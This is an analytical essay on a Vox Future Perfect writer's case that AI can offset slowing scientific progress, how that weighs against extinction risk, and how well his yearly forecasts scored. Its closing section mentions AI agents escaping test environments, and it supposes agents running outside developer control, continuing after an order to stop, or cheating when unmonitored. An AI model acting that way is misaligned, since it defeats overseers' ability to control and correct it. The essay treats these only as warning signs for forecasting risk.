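For the second premise, Walsh relies on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that industries from semiconductors to farming need far more researchers than they once did to keep growing at the same rate. Their reasoning is easiest to see as a multiplication:

growth = productivity of each researcher × number of researchers.

If the first number halves, the second must double to keep growth steady. Walsh also cites a 2023 study in *Nature* that analysed 45 million papers and nearly 4 million patents and found that new work was becoming less likely to send a field in a new direction. He expects the supply of researchers to shrink as birth rates fall and the United States turns away foreign scientists. Cold Takes' *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find* describes another way to increase the supply, by giving more of the people already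 alive the food, education and contacts they need to become innovators. AI is therefore one remedy among several, and Walsh himself thinks that restricting immigration hinders the production of new ideas.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Walsh supports with two kinds of example. The first is specialised programs that search a large space of possibilities. DeepMind's GraphCast produces a ten-day global weather forecast in under a minute. Another DeepMind program, GNoME, proposed 2.2 million new crystal structures and marked about 380,000 as probably stable, when people had confirmed only about 48,000. Walsh credits GNoME with hundreds of years' worth of discovery, which is too generous, because a predicted crystal is only a candidate until someone makes it and finds a use for it.

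His other examples do more of a scientist's job. Coscientist, built at Carnegie Mellon University around a language model, read equipment manuals, planned chemistry experiments and ran the instruments. Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, read the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and picked out an existing glaucoma drug as a possible treatment. It then designed follow-up experiments and analysed the results, which supported its idea. People did the laboratory work and checked the output.

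That last detail limits how much AI can help. If reading and analysis take up 40 percent of a project's time and AI reduces that to zero, the project still takes 60 percent as long as before, so a team can finish only about two-thirds more projects. The benefit of a single improvement would also fade. If research productivity falls by 4 percent a year, it halves in 17 years (0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.5), so an AI that doubled every researcher's output would only make up for 17 years of decline. AI would have to keep getting better at research to offset the decline permanently.

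Walsh himself noted further limits. The specialised programs work in fields that are rich in data and mathematically structured, such as proteins, crystals and the atmosphere, which leaves out a good deal of science. He also warned that language models are "very good at confidently mangling" scientific papers, and that AI running a laboratory without proper checks could multiply bad experiments faster than people could audit them. His examples therefore support the third premise best in a few well-measured fields. They don't yet show that AI will lower the cost of living, because predicting a protein's shape does not by itself reduce the price of a drug.

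### Whether the benefits answer the fear of extinction

In the December column, Walsh described a chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in which one line showed AI bringing almost unlimited wealth and another showed it wiping out humanity. He thought the "real missing line" was the one in the middle, where AI quietly helps scientists and makes life better and cheaper. He granted that shouting "stop" is rational for people who think the choice is between slop now and singularity or extinction later.

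But the middle line on the chart doesn't make the bottom one less likely, since AI might cure macular degeneration for 20 years and then destroy humanity. Walsh gave no odds for either future. In September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted about it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people then learned that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent or more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out that nobody has a scientific way to determine such odds.

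The benefits do still count, because delay has a cost. Suppose that AI-assisted science would save 10 million lives a year, so that a ten-year pause would cost 100 million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, the pause would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than

100 million ÷ 8 billion = 1.25 percentage points.

If the true risk were 10 percent, the pause would have to remove an eighth of it. If we also count 100 billion future people, as Walsh's argument in *End Times* implies we should, the threshold falls below 0.1 percentage points. A defender of the column could answer that a pause might not reduce the risk, since some countries would ignore it, or that AI might protect people from other threats. Both answers depend on claims about risk that useful discoveries can't establish, however many there are.

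Walsh's advice to direct AI towards science suggests a better reply. A program that only predicts the weather has no means of taking over, so society might get many of the benefits from specialised tools without building AGI. AlphaFold, GNoME and GraphCast are specialised tools of this kind, but Coscientist runs on a general language model. Walsh praises both kinds of system in the column without distinguishing their risks. The distinction matters because an AI that could do any scientist's job could also do an AI researcher's and help design its successor, which is how the fast takeoff in *End Times* begins. Walsh's solution to the shortage of ideas requires progress towards such an AI, because it lasts only if AI keeps getting better at research.

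Walsh devotes one sentence of the column to his greatest fear from 2019, warning that tools which speed up vaccine design could also speed up work on pathogens and chemical weapons.

### Funding and disclosures

The December column, *We're running out of good ideas*, ends with a notice that a grant from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, supported the series and that Vox had full discretion over the content. Vox also states on Walsh's author page that foundations and individual donors help fund Future Perfect, and that it keeps editorial decisions separate from fundraising. Such funding can influence which subjects a newsroom has time to cover, even if no donor sees a draft.

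Vox's parent company, Vox Media, signed a partnership agreement with OpenAI in 2024, which Vox has disclosed in articles about AI. Walsh still mocked OpenAI's mission statement the following year. In November 2025 he wrote about Open Philanthropy's change of name to Coefficient Giving and praised the organisation, which he joined in 2026, for its resources and rigour.

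## Walsh's forecasts and how they turned out

Walsh's columns gave no odds of an AI catastrophe, but he has given probabilities for other events. Every 1 January since 2020, Future Perfect's staff have published forecasts for the coming year, each with a probability, and on 31 December they grade them. In Future Perfect's *23 things we think will happen in 2023* (2023), Walsh explained that if the staff make five predictions at 80 percent, they expect four to come true. The writers initial their forecasts, so readers can tell which are Walsh's.

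### The grading rule

Future Perfect's *The 19 predictions that came true in 2025* (2025) counts 19 correct forecasts, 4 incorrect and 2 undecided. A forecast is correct if it gave an event a probability above 50 percent and the event happened, or below 50 percent and it didn't. With half a point for each undecided forecast, the staff scored 20 out of 25, or 80 percent.

This rule doesn't account for confidence. Walsh gave Iran a 30 percent chance of getting nuclear weapons in 2025 and got full credit when it did not. He would have got the same credit for saying 1 percent or 49 percent. The rule can also penalise a reasonable forecast. Dylan Scott gave a 30 percent chance that a gambling scandal would get an All-Star athlete suspended. It happened, so his forecast counted as wrong, although events with a 30 percent chance should happen about three times in ten.

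The headline adds to the confusion. Of the 19 "predictions that came true", 10 concerned events that did not happen.

### Walsh's own calls

Walsh initialled three forecasts in the 2023 list and four in the 2025 list. None was about AI, but two of the 2025 forecasts were about nuclear weapons and disease, which were among the threats in *End Times*.

| Year | Event | Walsh's probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
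|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The US enters a recession | 70% | No | 0.4900 |
| 2023 | *Top Gun: Maverick* does not win Best Picture | 75% | Yes | 0.0625 |
| 2023 | The Philadelphia Eagles win the Super Bowl | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| 2025 | Benjamin Netanyahu is still Israel's prime minister at the end of November | 75% | Yes | 0.0625 |
| 2025 | Ukraine and Russia reach a ceasefire | 75% | No | 0.5625 |
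| 2025 | Iran gets nuclear weapons | 30% | No | 0.0900 |
| 2025 | The World Health Organization (WHO) declares H5N1 bird flu a pandemic | 25% | No | 0.0625 |

The last column is the basis of the Brier score, which does take account of confidence. For each forecast, we subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the probability and square the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Walsh's score for 2025 is

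(0.0625 + 0.5625 + 0.09 + 0.0625) / 4 ≈ 0.19.

Walsh's Brier score for all seven forecasts is about 0.20, somewhat better than he would have scored by always saying 50 percent. Two confident forecasts that proved wrong, on the recession and the ceasefire, account for three-quarters of the total error.

Those misses don't show that his probabilities were wrong. If an event really has probability *p*, the expected squared gap is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.1875 for a 75 percent forecast. If all seven of Walsh's probabilities were right, the expected average would be 0.19, which is almost exactly what he scored.

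But seven forecasts are far too few to show that they were. If the ceasefire had happened, his 2025 score would have been 0.07, which is excellent. If the ceasefire had not happened and Netanyahu had also lost office, it would have been 0.32, worse than always saying 50 percent. By Future Perfect's rule Walsh got five of the seven right, and someone who tossed a coin for each would do at least that well about 23 percent of the time. His colleagues' 19 graded forecasts for 2025 have a Brier score of about 0.15, but some of their questions were easier. For example, Dylan Matthews gave a 5 percent chance that Trump would dissolve the Department of Education, which would have required an act of Congress.

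Walsh made one forecast about AI in the 2024 list, that OpenAI would release GPT-5 that year. Radical Blog, published by a venture capital firm, was still noting "persistent delays" as the year ended, and the model came out in August 2025. A failed forecast above 50 percent has a squared gap of more than 0.25, so this one would make his average worse.

### What the grades leave out

Walsh's explanations are more informative than his grades. He wrote that he had given too much weight to war-weariness in Ukraine and too little to how much each side cared about not losing. He had assumed the war would end as the Korean War did, with a stalemate and then an armistice, but the stalemate did not lead to an armistice.

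For his Iran forecast, Walsh had said that the country would count as getting nuclear weapons if it enriched enough uranium for one bomb to about 90 percent purity. By June, international inspectors estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms at 60 percent, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further. Israeli and American attacks then wrecked parts of the programme. Inspectors had not seen Iran reach 90 percent, so it had not got nuclear weapons by Walsh's definition, but the danger had grown a good deal before the attacks.

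His bird flu forecast may have been too high. Walsh has followed H5N1 since 2003 and wrote that he wonders every January whether this will be the year of the pandemic. If the chance had been 25 percent in each of those 22 years, the chance of getting through all of them without one would have been

0.75²² ≈ 0.002, or 0.2 percent.

So 25 percent makes sense only if 2025 was much more dangerous than a typical year. It may have been, since the virus had become established in American dairy cattle and had infected nearly 70 people in the United States since April 2024. The verdict "correct call" doesn't show whether the risk was that high.

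His number is also hard to check against other people's. Metaculus, a forecasting site that worked with Future Perfect on the 2025 list, asked the public whether the WHO would declare H5 bird flu a Public Health Emergency of International Concern, which the WHO can do well before a pandemic. It declared one over Covid-19 about six weeks before it called the outbreak a pandemic.

### The two calls for 2026

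Walsh made two forecasts in Future Perfect's *26 things we think will happen in 2026* (2026), which the staff will grade on 31 December.

He put the chance of a US recession at 55 percent and listed the bursting of an AI bubble as the first trigger. Part of that has happened. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). But a fall in share prices is not a recession, and the forecast remains open as of early December.

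The recession forecast may be hard to grade even at the end of the month. Walsh will count a recession if the National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, says one began in 2026. But the bureau took a year to announce that a recession had begun in December 2007. If it has not ruled in time, Walsh will look for two consecutive quarters of falling output. The figures for the last quarter don't come out until January, so a downturn that began in the autumn could meet neither test.

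His other forecast gave a 60 percent chance that a mainly AI-generated song would reach number one on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart. A song would count only if AI had generated the core of the music and either the creators admitted this or reporters credibly established it. Walsh thought AI was already good enough and the remaining obstacle was getting attention. An AI-made country song had topped a smaller Billboard chart for digital sales, and the streaming service Deezer had reported that a third of the tracks uploaded each day were AI-generated.

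Deezer (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the share now exceeds half on peak days. But these tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations. Walsh was right about the obstacle, but that obstacle makes his 60 percent forecast look too high.

### His colleagues' forecasts about AI

Future Perfect's more informative AI forecasts came from other writers. In the 2023 list, Matthews gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would release GPT-4 that year, which it did in March. Sigal Samuel gave a 90 percent chance that a company would knowingly release a biased image or video model.

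Matthews gave a 30 percent chance that a major lab would formally claim in 2025 to have achieved AGI. None did, and he wrote that he would be surprised if one did in 2026. The absence of a claim is weak evidence of how close anyone was to AGI, because a company may have commercial reasons to make such a claim early or to avoid it.

Samuel's first forecast for 2026 is a better measure of progress. She gave a 75 percent chance that an AI system would succeed at least half the time on a task that takes people 16 hours. She based this on work by METR, a research group that compares AI systems with people on tasks of different lengths. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had reached 4 hours and 49 minutes, and the length had been doubling every seven months. Getting from there to 16 hours takes

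log₂(16 / 4.82) ≈ 1.73 doublings, or about 12 months.

So on the existing trend, AI would reach 16 hours just before the end of 2026. Samuel allowed for a slowdown in computing power and warned that success on these tasks would not mean AI could do a person's whole job. As of December 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the forecast looks likely to come true.

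She also gave a 90 percent chance that the United States would not enact a comprehensive federal law on AI safety in 2026. That forecast looks safe too, but the government gained a good deal of power over AI without a new law. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) described the result as a licensing system in practice.

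Many forecasters have done worse on AI. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The largest misses came from the public and from superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected more progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

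Walsh made the opposite mistake with GPT-5, expecting it sooner than it came out. But a release date depends partly on a company's plans, and one late product is weak evidence about whether he underestimates AI in general.

Future Perfect's 80 percent also doesn't show that its staff have avoided the errors Todd found. The scorecard in *Predictions*, from the yearly State of AI Report, lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48 percent if partial hits count as misses. Future Perfect forecasts many subjects besides AI and gets credit when events it considered unlikely don't happen. Of the 12 graded forecasts for 2025 that it gave more than a 50 percent chance, nine came true, which is still a good result, but none of the 12 was about AI.

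### Why yearly forecasts cannot test a fear of extinction

If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts that predicted it. A forecaster who puts the chance at zero therefore gets a perfect Brier score in every year that someone is around to calculate it, and one who says 1 percent always does slightly worse, even if 1 percent is right.

Survival is also weak evidence when the yearly risk is small. Suppose we think it equally likely that the risk is 1 percent a year or 0.1 percent a year. After ten years without a catastrophe, the probability that the higher figure is correct falls only from 50 percent to

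0.99¹⁰ / (0.99¹⁰ + 0.999¹⁰) ≈ 0.48, or 48 percent.

Even that calculation assumes the danger was present throughout. Until someone builds a superintelligence, no one can directly test Walsh's claim that people would lose control of it.

The philosopher Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, doubts that people should give much weight to such numbers. Faced with a claim that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of destroying humanity by 2030, she would ask who made it, who benefits if people believe it and what data support it. These are good questions, especially when a forecaster has no record on similar events. But she also calls our record of predicting disruptive technology abysmal, which is a reason to distrust reassuring forecasts as well. Most of the errors Todd found were on the reassuring side.

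Forecasts of intermediate events can help, provided that people who fear AI and people who don't would expect different results. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI will escape human control at 10 percent. They think a certain warning sign has a 60 percent chance of appearing this year if AI is going to escape control, and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. If the sign appears, their estimate should rise to

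(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25, or 25 percent.

If it doesn't appear, their estimate should fall to about 5 percent. These inputs are made up, but the calculation shows how an event that harms nobody could change a belief about extinction.

Several such events would bear on the argument in *End Times*. If an AI system designed a much better successor with little human help, a fast takeoff would look more plausible. The agents that got out of their test environments in 2026 were a warning that confinement can fail. It would be worse if a developer discovered that an agent had been running outside the developer's control for months, or had kept working after an authorised order to stop. Evidence that more capable models cheat less, even when there is no sign that they are being monitored, would be reassuring.

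A journalist could give each of these forecasts a probability on 1 January and grade it on 31 December. Samuel's 16-hour forecast is the most relevant to existential risk, because an AI that can work alone for longer can do more of the research needed to build its successor. Neither of Walsh's forecasts for 2026 bears on whether people could control such an AI.
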